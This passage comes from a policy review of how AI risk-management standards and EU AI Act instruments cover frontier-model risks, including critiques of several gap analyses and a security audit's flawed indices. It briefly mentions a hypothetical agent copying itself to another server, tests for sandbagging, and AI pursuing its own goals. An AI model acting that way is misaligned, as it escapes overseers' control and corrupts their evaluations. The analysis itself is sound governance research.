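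The developers' options are more concrete. Meta's thresholds led directly to "stop development", "do not release" or "release". Several companies gave the decision to senior managers but rarely described what information those managers would see or how they would compare it with the thresholds.

Risk treatment covers the measures an organisation takes to change a risk. Under the standards, the organisation selects and justifies a measure, plans how to carry it out, checks that it works and decides whether the remaining (residual) risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation repeats the cycle. ISO/IEC 23894 rarely mentions the measures that matter most for frontier models, such as layered defences, misuse filters and staged release.

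Developers' frameworks include safeguards, but most lack a process for choosing them and deciding whether they are sufficient. OpenAI was a rare exception. Meta assessed residual risk before a release. Microsoft considered whether a model's marginal benefits outweigh its residual risk, which raises the question of whose benefits count, since the company gains from a release and much of the risk falls on other people.

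Guide 51 also ranks safety measures, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and lastly information for users. Design comes first because it removes a danger permanently, whereas guards can fail and users can ignore warnings. For a language model, the closest equivalent to inherently safe design is probably keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

In the 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that this can work for complex knowledge, such as science and engineering, but works less well for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. The ranking in Guide 51 may therefore be right for risks like help with a pathogen but wrong for abusive language. An organisation that followed the ranking without checking it could rely on a measure that has little effect.

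The memo ends each stage with recommendations for future standards, 21 in all. By a rough count, only about five draw on practices that developers follow but the standards lack, such as incident reporting, outside assessment and triggers for deeper analysis. Most of the others are to keep what existing standards already contain and make it specific to frontier AI. The memo identifies several gaps in the standards, but it criticizes the developers at least as much.

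### Open problems, in three classes

Ziosi and 28 co-authors used a different method in their 2026 review. They divided risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and reviewed the literature on each. For every step, they describe what it involves, what current practice and standards offer, what frontier AI makes harder, and which problems remain open. They suggest who should work on each problem but deliberately do not propose solutions.

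The review examines processes and does not start from a fixed set of risks. It does not cover security measures or several activities that run through every stage, including monitoring and communication. The group gives Guide 51 priority over ISO 31000 on safety matters.

The group puts each open problem into one of three classes:

- **No scientific or technical consensus.** Outside assessors need deep access to a model to test it rigorously, for example, but experts have not agreed how much access is safe to give.
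- **Conflict with established risk management.** The usual methods do not fit frontier AI, or frontier AI practice departs from them.
- **Poor implementation.** People broadly agree on what to do, but organisations do not do it. Several frameworks call for attention to foreseeable misuse, for example, and most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

Of the review's 39 problems, nearly half fall into the second class, about a third into the third, and about a fifth into the first. More than half of the problems without scientific consensus concern risk analysis, where developers try to work out what test results mean for the real world. None of the ten planning problems is in that class. If this is right, better science would mainly help with risk analysis, and much of the remaining work falls to standards bodies, regulators and the companies.

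The counts do not measure how good each stage is. Risk evaluation has only four problems, the fewest of any stage, but the group warns that a short list may mean researchers have not yet explored an area well enough to describe its problems. It also calls the list illustrative, not exhaustive.

### Three places where the standards do not fit

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001, which the memo had set aside, should work out its role in relation to an AI system, such as provider, producer or customer. Ziosi and colleagues argue that frontier AI blurs these roles, since some companies are both producers and providers, and customers adapt models for new purposes. A hospital that further trains a general-purpose model on its own records, for example, becomes something like a producer. There is no standard way to list such dependencies or divide responsibility between the parties, so no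 one may be responsible for a particular risk.

Another concerns the techniques for finding hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team combines each parameter of a design, such as the flow through a pipe, with prompts such as "no", "more" and "less", then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. For example, a blocked valve might cause "no flow", and a failed pump control might cause "more flow".

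The technique works because a chemical plant has a design intent from which it can deviate. Ziosi and colleagues note that the general-purpose nature and complex interactions of frontier systems strain methods that engineers developed for bounded, predictable systems. A general-purpose model has no single correct behavior. Its developers may have trained it to give clear, accurate answers about toxins, and whether such an answer is hazardous depends on who asked.

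The third problem is how to judge a model's total risk. Under an established principle, a change that increases one risk may still be acceptable if it reduces other risks by at least as much. This makes sense when the risks are similar, as when a new road layout causes more minor collisions at one junction but prevents a larger number at another. For a frontier model, the same reasoning might allow a developer to offset weaker protection against biological weapons with better protection against cyber-attacks.

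The companies' frameworks mostly avoid the issue by judging risks one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues find it especially unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. It seems that it should, at least for catastrophic risks, because safety in one field doesn't help the victims of a disaster in another. But that rule would still miss a model with several risks just below their limits, each tolerable on its own.

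### Findings without a rating rule

Neither Oxford work explains how its authors derived their findings from the documents they read. The memo has no scale for deciding whether a standard addresses a subject, and it doesn't specify how many people read each document or how they settled disagreements.

This matters least for findings that something specific is present or absent, since anyone with a copy of Guide 51 can check whether section 6.1 mentions early indicators. It matters more when a finding depends on how generously one reads a general clause. The memo states that ISO 31000 does not "explicitly" address incident reporting, but also that it covers communication inside and outside the organisation. A reader who accepted general clauses as coverage might find no gap in incident reporting.

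The small sample also matters for statements about how common a practice is. The memo uses words such as "some", "often" and "rarely", and in a sample of five, "some" could mean two or four. It names Meta and Microsoft as examples on residual risk, so it is unclear whether the other three companies omitted the subject or the memo did not list them. Amazon, one example of a company with a single threshold for each risk, is not in the sample.

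*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checked the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria. It published quotations and reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can find and dispute individual judgements. The choice of criteria and weights is still a matter of judgement. The paper grades companies rather than standards, but its method could also be applied to ISO documents.

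A rating rule might also have helped with the three classes in the 2026 review. Companies measure marginal risk against different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. The review calls this "the absence of a shared baseline" and a departure from how older industries measure risk. It puts the problem under poor implementation, the class for subjects on which people already agree, but either of the other two classes seems to fit better. If the review had included tests for each class, readers could tell whether this was a mistake or a deliberate choice.

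Expert readers have advantages over a scoring scheme. They noticed that "evaluation" means different things in the two sets of documents, which a mapper who matches headings could easily miss. They could also explain why a practice is missing and where a standards committee might find a model for it. The Oxford findings are therefore more useful as a list of specific gaps to check than as an estimate of how much of frontier risk the standards cover.

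### How independent the two works are

The memo and the 2026 review both conclude that existing standards do not suit frontier AI well, but the review is only weak confirmation of the memo. The two share seven authors, including the lead author, and the review cites the memo as part of the research it builds on. Both also follow stages from ISO 31000, so both could easily miss a weakness that falls outside those stages.

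The overlap extends well beyond Oxford. Nada Madkour and Jessica Newman, who worked on the Berkeley profiles, co-wrote the 2026 review with others, including Peter Slattery, who led the work on the MIT AI Risk Repository, and Kristina Fort, whose 2024 paper described how little standards bodies had written about frontier safety. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., April 2026) addresses how to put the EU Code into practice. Twelve of its 17 authors had worked on the memo, the review or both. The 65 criteria for grading companies also follow a framework by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the memo, and others.

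Overlapping authorship is normal in a small field, and it does not make the findings wrong. Of the review's 29 authors, 22 had no part in the memo, and the review's survey of the literature could have contradicted the memo's comparison of documents. The review also includes a note that authorship does not imply agreement with everything in it. But a reader who counts the Berkeley profiles, the memo and the review as separate sources will overestimate how many people have reached the same conclusion independently.

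Independence matters more for findings that are harder to check. An SC 42 committee member who has never worked with the Oxford group could check the claims about incident reporting and early indicators in an afternoon. The claim that developers seldom justify their thresholds would take longer to test, because someone would first have to decide what counts as a justification.

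## Reviews that measure standards against legal requirements

Reviewers of standards for the EU AI Act can take their criteria from the law, whereas the Berkeley and Oxford groups had to choose their own. The Act sets requirements for AI providers and gives standards a formal role in showing compliance. Legal criteria are harder to dismiss as one group's opinion, but they can only reveal gaps on subjects the law covers.

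### How a standard gains legal effect

The EU AI Act states its requirements broadly. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, give two examples: people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and its data must have "appropriate statistical properties". The Act doesn't specify what counts as effective or appropriate.

A harmonised standard sets out in detail how to meet legal requirements. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write it, they adopt it by consensus, and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows the cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it does not. Providers can choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show that they comply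 in another way.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Commission adopted its request for standards in May 2023. According to the law firm CMS, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, released a draft of EN 18286 for public comment on 30 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the presumption of conformity applies to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management for high-risk systems. Following EN 18286 does not give a company this presumption for any other article.

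A reviewer can work through the Act in the same way, one requirement at a time, checking whether an existing standard has a clause on the subject. If one does, the reviewer then checks whether the clause is a requirement or only advice, whether it protects the people the law protects, and whether an assessor could tell if a company has followed it.

A review's result depends on which part of the Act it starts from. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and GPAI models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The high-risk rules cover systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and medical devices. The duties for GPAI models with systemic risk, which bear most directly on catastrophic harm, are in a separate chapter.

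### The Joint Research Centre's brief

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research body, published the policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* in 2024. The brief deals with high-risk systems. It describes the standards the Act needs on ten subjects and compares some of them with what ISO and IEC had written.

A document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. This rules out ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, and would also rule out the NIST AI RMF. The seven authors also warn against including too many requirements, especially abstract ones.

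| Subject | What the Act needs | What the brief found in existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identification and reduction of risks to people's health, safety and rights | ISO/IEC work takes "a very different approach" to the objectives and definition of risk |
| Data | Measures that fit the risks already identified | ISO/IEC work leaves out various aspects |
| Transparency | Information that lets users understand and oversee a system | An ISO/IEC taxonomy, then unfinished, could be a solid foundation if it covered risks to people |
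| Robustness | Tests under defined conditions | ISO/IEC standards had begun to cover some techniques |
| Cybersecurity | Defences against attacks such as data poisoning | General security controls apply in part, but work on AI-specific attacks was mostly guidance |
| Quality management | A system that ensures compliance with the Act | ISO/IEC 42001 has useful clauses, but its objectives and approach do not match the Act's |
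| Conformity assessment | Procedures for checking high-risk systems | ISO's general tools provide a basis |

The brief also criticises existing standards for focusing on organisations. An organisation can have good policies and still sell a dangerous product, so the Joint Research Centre wants standards that cover each product from its first design to its use and later modification. The brief adds that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

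The brief gives summary judgements, with no table of clauses or rating scale, and its main finding on risk relies on an earlier Joint Research Centre study and a Commission webinar. Pouget and Zuhdi report that a study by the centre rated eight promising AI standards as middling or poor for maturity and level of detail, and expected compliance with almost all of them to be hard to assess. The centre is not a neutral outsider, because it is part of the Commission, which requests the standards and decides whether to cite them. But its staff are well placed to know what the Commission is likely to accept.

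Pouget and Zuhdi explain why AI standards tend to lack detail. For medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV, a Commission specification sets out how many experiments to run, who should administer the test, what to measure and which scores count as a pass. Engineers can check traditional software piece by piece against its design. But nobody designs the inner workings of a machine-learning model by hand, so people have to judge it by testing, and test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in new situations. Standards writers therefore focus on governance, transparency and human control, where they can set definite requirements.

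### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

The disagreement over the definition of risk matters most for catastrophic harm. ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act covers risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The Joint Research Centre sees "fundamental differences" between managing these two kinds of risk.

For small harms, the two approaches often lead to similar decisions. A shop whose chatbot insults customers will lose some of them, so it has its own reason to fix the problem. The approaches lead to different decisions when the harm exceeds what the organisation could lose.

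Suppose a developer is worth €10 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model causes a disaster costing the public €5 trillion. The developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is €1 million a year, while the public's is €500 million. A safeguard that removes the risk for €20 million a year would not be worth the money if only the developer's losses counted, but would be well worth it if the public's losses counted.

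ISO 31000 lets each company decide whether to count harm to the public, but a standard that supports a safety law must require companies to count it.

Even if the definition changes so that providers look for harm to people, each provider still assesses only its own system. If 40 providers build medical tools on the same model and one flaw disables them all, each might record a modest risk to its own patients, and no one would be responsible for adding up the 40 risks.

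### The risk management draft, prEN 18228

JTC 21 is writing its own risk management standard for the Act. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), went to their national members for comment on 7 May 2026. Its wording could still change before publication, which is planned for 30 March 2027.

The draft defines risk the way the Joint Research Centre asked. Its scope includes the sentence "This document is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations." It takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51 but changes the definition of harm to include interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts as harm only when it can injure people or interfere with their rights.

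This definition can include catastrophes because it covers injury to groups of people and sets no upper limit on severity. A blackout that shut down hospitals would count as harm. But several other features make the draft poorly suited to the most severe risks.

It applies to AI systems and is built around a system's intended purpose and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Misuse can be deliberate, so a provider should consider users with bad intentions, but how far this goes is open to argument. Suppose a hospital's triage assistant runs on a general-purpose model that contains a good deal of information about toxins. A strict assessor might expect the provider to test whether staff could get that information out of it, while a more lenient one might say that such misuse of a triage tool isn't reasonably foreseeable.

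Loss of control fits the draft's scope less well. If an agent whose job is to tidy a database copies itself to another server, the copying is neither an intended use nor misuse by a person. The draft defines a hazard as any potential source of harm, so a provider could include this one, but the scope does not prompt providers to look for it.

The draft also measures a system's suitability against the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it explains as currently accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research. This is sensible for most products, but some of the most relevant tests for frontier models, such as those for sandbagging, are still experimental, so a provider could argue that it did not have to run them.

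Finally, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Pouget and Zuhdi found that standards writers at CEN and CENELEC did not want to set such levels for fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that these decisions belong in the democratic process. The argument seems at least as strong for catastrophic risk, since a technical committee has no obvious mandate to decide what chance of a pandemic is tolerable. The GPAI Code of Practice also leaves that decision to developers, so neither document sets a public limit on the risk.

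The draft addresses some of the weaknesses that Ziosi and colleagues found in general standards and company frameworks. It includes a process for setting criteria for a system's overall residual risk, a separate evaluation of that risk, and a clause on collecting and acting on information after release. These could be useful models for a standard on frontier AI.

### The quality management standard, EN 18286

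EN 18286 is further along than prEN 18228, which is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC have published EN 18286, and the Commission has cited it. It sets requirements for the system of policies, procedures and records that a provider uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the law.

In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), quality "can be understood as compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that the AI Act places on providers. ISO/IEC 42001 starts instead from the organisation's own objectives. The draft also has a clause on reporting serious incidents, which was one of the gaps Ziosi and colleagues found in general standards.

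JTC 21 made the scope of EN 18286 more explicit in the final version. The draft covered organisations that provide AI systems, and the final version adds that the standard is "primarily intended" for those that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. The developer of a frontier model could adopt the standard voluntarily and might be better organised as a result, but it would gain no presumption that it had met the Act's duties on systemic risk.

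Neither standard therefore applies directly to GPAI models. The Joint Research Centre does expect both to cover high-risk systems built with these models. The provider of such a system assesses all of it, including the model, but only for the risks of that system's use.

### What the GPAI duties would require of a standard

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of GPAI models with systemic risk four main duties. The table compares these duties with the 2026 draft of prEN 18228 and the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 to give a rough idea of how much a GPAI standard would have to add.

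| Duty under Article 55 | Nearest European provision | What a GPAI standard would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | prEN 18228, clause 8, on test plans and testing in real-world conditions | Tests of what the model could do for any user, whatever its intended purpose |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | prEN 18228, clauses 6 to 10, on analysing, evaluating and controlling risk | Risks that spread across a market or come from many systems at once |
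| Track, document and report serious incidents | EN 18286, clause 9.5 | Incidents traced to a model, including those before its release |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | No dedicated clause in either text | Protection of model weights against theft |

The existing clauses on process could be adapted fairly easily. Testing and systemic risk would be harder to address, and the Oxford review found no scientific consensus on many of the problems in those areas.

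### The legal role of the Code of Practice

Until a harmonised standard exists, the Act lets providers of GPAI models use a code of practice, currently the GPAI Code, to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes codes and harmonised standards as similar practical tools, except that standards also provide a presumption of conformity. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that neither signs it nor follows a harmonised standard must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

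The Commission has been able to fine GPAI providers that breach those duties since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). On 29 August, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered model safety, security, independent external evaluations and post-release monitoring, all of which the Code also covers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

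The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses the Code's Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets each provision by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose, then compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report turns this division into a detailed checklist.

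Commitment 8 is one of the more conventional parts of the Code, with precedents in other industries to borrow from. It still needed its own report, which suggests that an assessor would struggle to apply the Code's newer provisions consistently without similar help.

### The dispute over extreme risks

The Code requires signatories to assess four grave risks in every case and to look for others. Critics think that EU law on general-purpose AI models gives too much weight to extreme capabilities and too little to harms that are already widespread, such as discrimination.

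Hacker and colleagues make this argument about the Act, but it is also relevant to the Code, which takes its definition of systemic risk from the Act. They see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They also criticise the Act's main numerical test, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, regardless of how many people or institutions rely on the model.

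They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which bases its systemic-risk duties on reach and applies them to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The risks it lists include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public debate, and harm to minors.

The AI Act deals with discrimination outside the Code, which is reasonable but leaves a gap. A recruitment tool that rejects women is a high-risk system, and under prEN 18228 its provider should look for interference with fundamental rights. The Code can then concentrate on dangers that no single use reveals. But a general chatbot that gives millions of women worse career advice than men is probably not a high-risk system, and discrimination is not one of the four risks its developer must always assess.

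Hacker and colleagues also argue that the Act overlooks risks from interactions between many AI agents, and this part of their criticism matters more for catastrophic risk. Several agents with modest abilities could together cause a serious failure that a test of the most capable model would not reveal. Widening the definition to include such failures would make the law better at preventing catastrophe, whatever one thinks of its treatment of discrimination.

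### No request for a standard on systemic risk

Article 40 of the Act, as first enacted (European Union, 2024), requires the Commission to request harmonised standards covering all the requirements for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", the obligations for GPAI models, including those with systemic risk. The wording leaves room to argue about whether and when the Commission must request the standards for GPAI models.

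The European Commission does not seem to have requested standards for the general-purpose AI (GPAI) obligations. The Joint Research Centre's brief states that the original request excluded them, and the recitals of the amended request still refer to high-risk systems. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) and the Commission's FAQ both link JTC 21's standards to the requirements for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the first standard in July, places it in a suite for high-risk AI.

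Standards bodies can start a project on frontier models without a request from the Commission. But a harmonised standard is by definition one that the Commission requested, so such a project would not lead to a presumption of conformity unless a request followed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, partly because the standards were late. The duties for GPAI models already apply. The standards in progress therefore support rules that companies do not yet have to follow, while the rules on systemic risk rely on the Code alone.

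There is a case for relying on a code instead of a standard for GPAI for now. If a GPAI standard took as long as EN 18286, one requested in December 2026 would be usable in about the spring of 2030, and its tests might be out of date by then. A code is quicker to revise, but it gives companies less legal certainty and does not go through the national votes and comment period required for a European standard.

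On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency also matters to gap analysts, who need access to draft standards to check them.

The Joint Research Centre's brief does not examine Chinese national standards. Those standards support Chinese law, so a legal review of them would need a different checklist from the one used for EU law. That review would show whether they serve Chinese regulators' purposes. To find out whether they address biological weapons or loss of control better than European standards do, a reviewer would have to check both against the same independent list of risks.

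## Studies that score coverage in numbers

Most of the comparisons so far describe gaps in words, but three studies quantify them. In the first, five auditors looked for security weaknesses in three AI frameworks. In the second, a language model sorted about 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover. In the third, one person scored 21 well-known texts on a four-point scale. None of the studies' headline figures measures the share of grave risks that formal standards address.

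### A line-by-line security audit

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) audited the NIST AI RMF, the UK's AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit and the EU's ALTAI. The toolkit comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, is a checklist that an expert group wrote for the European Commission for organisations to assess their own systems.

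Madhavan and colleagues call all three documents standards, although none is a formal standard and two of them, the toolkit and ALTAI, are not security documents. They accept that these two exist to safeguard people's rights or promote trustworthy AI, and that security is a side issue in both. They audited them because, they argue, many organisations treat such documents as security guides. A bad result therefore means that a document is a poor substitute for a security standard, not that it fails at its intended purpose.

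Five researchers who were not co-authors of the paper read the documents separately. Each noted any passage that could weaken security or expose sensitive data if an organisation followed it exactly as written. The group then dropped the concerns it could not agree on.

Like a crosswalk, this method starts from the text rather than from a list of threats. The auditors could object to a vague instruction about data, but no line in the NIST framework would prompt them to note that biological weapons are missing. The paper lists a related limitation, that the method makes no allowance for concerns the auditors overlooked.

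The auditors agreed closely on which passages raised a concern. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures do not cover the auditors' ratings of how likely and how severe each problem was, and they settled differences over those ratings by discussion. The indices depend on the ratings, so the high agreement supports the number of concerns more than the index scores.

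Four outside specialists then checked some of the concerns, mostly the more serious ones. A concern stayed in the count if at least three of the four thought it real or plausible. The specialists rejected nine concerns about the NIST document, two about the ICO toolkit and one about ALTAI, which left 136 in total. The auditors sorted these by root cause.

| Root cause | NIST AI RMF | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
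|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process | 32 | 9 | 19 |
| Ambiguous specification | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Data vulnerability | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| Unenforceable security control | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 78 | 30 | 28 |

Typical examples are the toolkit's advice on mapping data flows, which is only a suggestion, and the undefined phrase "acceptable limits" in the NIST document.

The NIST document's lead may partly reflect its length, since a longer text gives auditors more passages to object to. The paper calls the document the "NIST AI RMF 1.0 Playbook" in some places, including the results table, but names only the framework in others, such as the abstract. The Playbook is a companion guide and is much longer than the framework.

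### The four indices

Each concern gets a probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and a severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). Its risk score is one multiplied by the other, so a concern that the auditors rate as likely (4) and critical (3) scores 12 out of a possible 20. Madhavan and colleagues build four indices from these ratings:

- Risk Severity Index (RSI) = sum of all risk scores ÷ number of concerns. This is the average risk score.
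- Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS) = sum of risk scores for one root cause ÷ sum of all risk scores. Each root cause has its own RCVS, and the results table gives the average.
- Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI) = for each root cause, its share of the concerns × its RCVS, added up over all root causes.
- Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) = number of concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ number of all concerns × 100.

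The table below shows the published results. The last column is the CSGP recalculated from the paper's counts of high and extremely high concerns.

| Document | RSI | Average RCVS | AVPI | CSGP | CSGP recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 10.54 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
| ICO toolkit | 10.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 80.00% | 63.3% |
| ALTAI | 9.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 75.00% | 60.7% |

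According to Madhavan and colleagues, ALTAI's AVPI of 0.51 makes it the most exposed to attack. The calculation can be followed from the table of root causes. ALTAI has 28 concerns, and the shares for its three root causes are 19/28 (0.68), 5/28 (0.18) and 4/28 (0.14). If the concerns under each root cause are about equally serious on average, each root cause's RCVS is the same as its share of the concerns. The index is then

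0.68² + 0.18² + 0.14² = 0.46 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.51.

The same shortcut gives 0.29 for the NIST document and 0.30 for the toolkit, matching the published figures, so the severity ratings make almost no difference to the result. In practice, the AVPI is a sum of squared shares, a formula economists use to measure market concentration. Here it measures how far one root cause dominates a document's concerns. ALTAI scores highest because two-thirds of its concerns have the same root cause. A document with a single trivial flaw would score 1, the maximum, so the index is a poor guide to how easily anyone could attack a system.

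A simpler problem with the average RCVS is that it depends only on the number of root causes in a document. Each root cause's score is a share of the same total, so the scores add up to 1 and their average is 1 divided by the number of root causes. The NIST document and the toolkit each have four root causes and score 0.25, while ALTAI has three and scores 0.33. It has three only because the specialists rejected its one concern in the fourth category. Had they accepted it, ALTAI would also have scored 0.25. Madhavan and colleagues instead interpret ALTAI's higher score as evidence that its weaknesses are concentrated in particular areas.

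### What the 69% figure means

The paper reports that the NIST framework "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks". This is a percentage of the identified risks only, so it doesn't show that the framework misses more than two-thirds of all AI risks.

The CSGP divides the number of more serious flaws by the total number of flaws that the auditors found in a document. The NIST document's score therefore means that 69% of the flaws found in it were serious. The formula doesn't check whether a document addresses a risk, and it doesn't count the risks that the document handles well.

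The index can also worsen when a document improves. In the ICO toolkit, 24 of the 30 concerns count as serious, which gives a score of 80%. If the ICO fixed only the six minor concerns, the toolkit would be slightly better, but its score would worsen to 100%.

The ranking of the three documents is fragile too. The paper reports 19 extremely high and 30 high concerns for the NIST document, which is 49 of 78, or 62.8%. The published figure is 69.23%, which would require 54. The counts for the other two documents also fall short, by four for ALTAI and five for the toolkit. A likely reason is that the paper has two versions of the rule for what counts as high. The formula for the index classifies a concern that is likely and of moderate severity as high, but the risk matrix in the appendix classifies it as medium. Under the matrix, the three documents are within three percentage points of each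 other, so the claim that the toolkit has the largest gap seems to depend on how the auditors classify this one combination of ratings.

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* contains other inconsistencies. One table swaps the counts for ALTAI and the NIST document. The discussion section gives the NIST document a CSGP of 56.41%, and gives ALTAI an AVPI of 4.23 and an RCVS of 8.50. The published formulas for AVPI and RCVS cannot produce a value above 1, so these two figures may be left over from an earlier version of the method.

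The individual concerns are more useful than the indices because readers can check each one against the passage it refers to. A few bear on grave risks, including the auditors' complaints that the NIST document does not specify when a system "exceeds risk tolerances" and that it is often unclear how to decommission third-party systems and models. The Berkeley group, which took a different approach, added material on risk thresholds that responds to a similar weakness.

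The audit is of little further use for assessing catastrophic risk. Its top severity level, "catastrophic", means complete loss of a system, a full data breach or comprehensive corruption of data. The scale has no level for a disaster that kills people outside the organisation. Multiplying short scales for likelihood and severity also underrates rare, extreme events. An unlikely total breach scores 1 × 4 = 4, which is lower than the 5 × 1 = 5 for a minor fault that occurs constantly.

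### Classifying a thousand documents with a language model

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 15 October 2025) reports a pilot in which researchers at MIT and CSET used a language model to read documents. They wanted to cover hundreds, and reading three line by line had taken five people.

The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI-related laws, regulations, standards and other governance texts. The model assessed how well each document covered each of the 24 risk subdomains in the MIT taxonomy. It also classified the documents by other features, such as the economic sectors they apply to.

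In a pilot to choose a model, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They picked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's summary of the pilot gives no agreement figures, so it is unclear whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the human reviewers or was only the best of the five models.

Six documents is also a small sample for this purpose. Each reviewer would have made 144 judgements on risk (6 × 24), which may be enough to test whether a model can recognise common subjects such as privacy, but is probably not enough for rare ones. If only one of the six documents discussed AI systems that pursue their own goals, the test of whether a model detects that subject would rest on one text.

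The MIT AI Risk Repository's 9 April 2026 update, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, extended the work to more than 1,000 documents. According to the learnbydoingwithsteven blog post *mapping the ai governance landscape*, the team replaced five levels of coverage with three (none, minimal and good) because three were more reliable, and revised the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. Fewer levels make it easier for raters to agree, but they also hide differences. A document that tells developers to test for one dangerous capability and a document with a full testing regime could both be rated "good coverage".

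The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, bases the current results on a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026.

| | Pilot (October 2025) | Current results (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most covered | Governance failure; AI system security; lack of transparency | AI system security; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness; loss of privacy; lack of transparency |
| Least covered | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | The same three, plus power centralisation and environmental harm |

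The bottom three stayed the same through the change of scale and the additional documents, so that part of the result seems fairly stable.

### Where the grave risks rank

Neither list includes the subdomains on dangerous capabilities (7.2), AI that pursues its own goals (7.1), or the use of AI for cyber-attacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2). Each must therefore rank between 6th and 19th out of 24.

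The range is wide enough that grave risks could rank just behind privacy and transparency or just ahead of environmental harm. Even an exact rank would show only how many documents touch on a subject compared with the others. If 300 documents mentioned dangerous capabilities in a sentence and 60 contained detailed rules on environmental harm, dangerous capabilities would rank higher, although a developer would learn more from the 60.

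Some names on the list of most covered risks are easy to misread. "AI system security" is about attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data. Attacks carried out with the help of AI come under 4.2. "Lack of capability or robustness" concerns systems that perform badly, which is almost the opposite of the worry about dangerous capabilities. An earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, concludes from these results that legislators are willing to devote attention and resources to "model safety". This is reasonable if model safety means security, robustness and transparency, but it would be wrong to conclude that legislators have dealt with weapons or loss of control.

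Coverage varies so much within the seventh group of the taxonomy that an average score for the whole group would describe none of its subdomains well. Lack of robustness and lack of transparency are among the most covered subdomains, while AI welfare and multi-agent risks are among the least. The two subdomains that matter most for loss of control fall in between.

The low rank of multi-agent risks is the result most relevant to catastrophic risk. Hacker and colleagues criticised the EU AI Act for overlooking failures that arise when many AI agents interact, and judging by the archive, US documents mostly overlook them too.

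### Limits of the mapping

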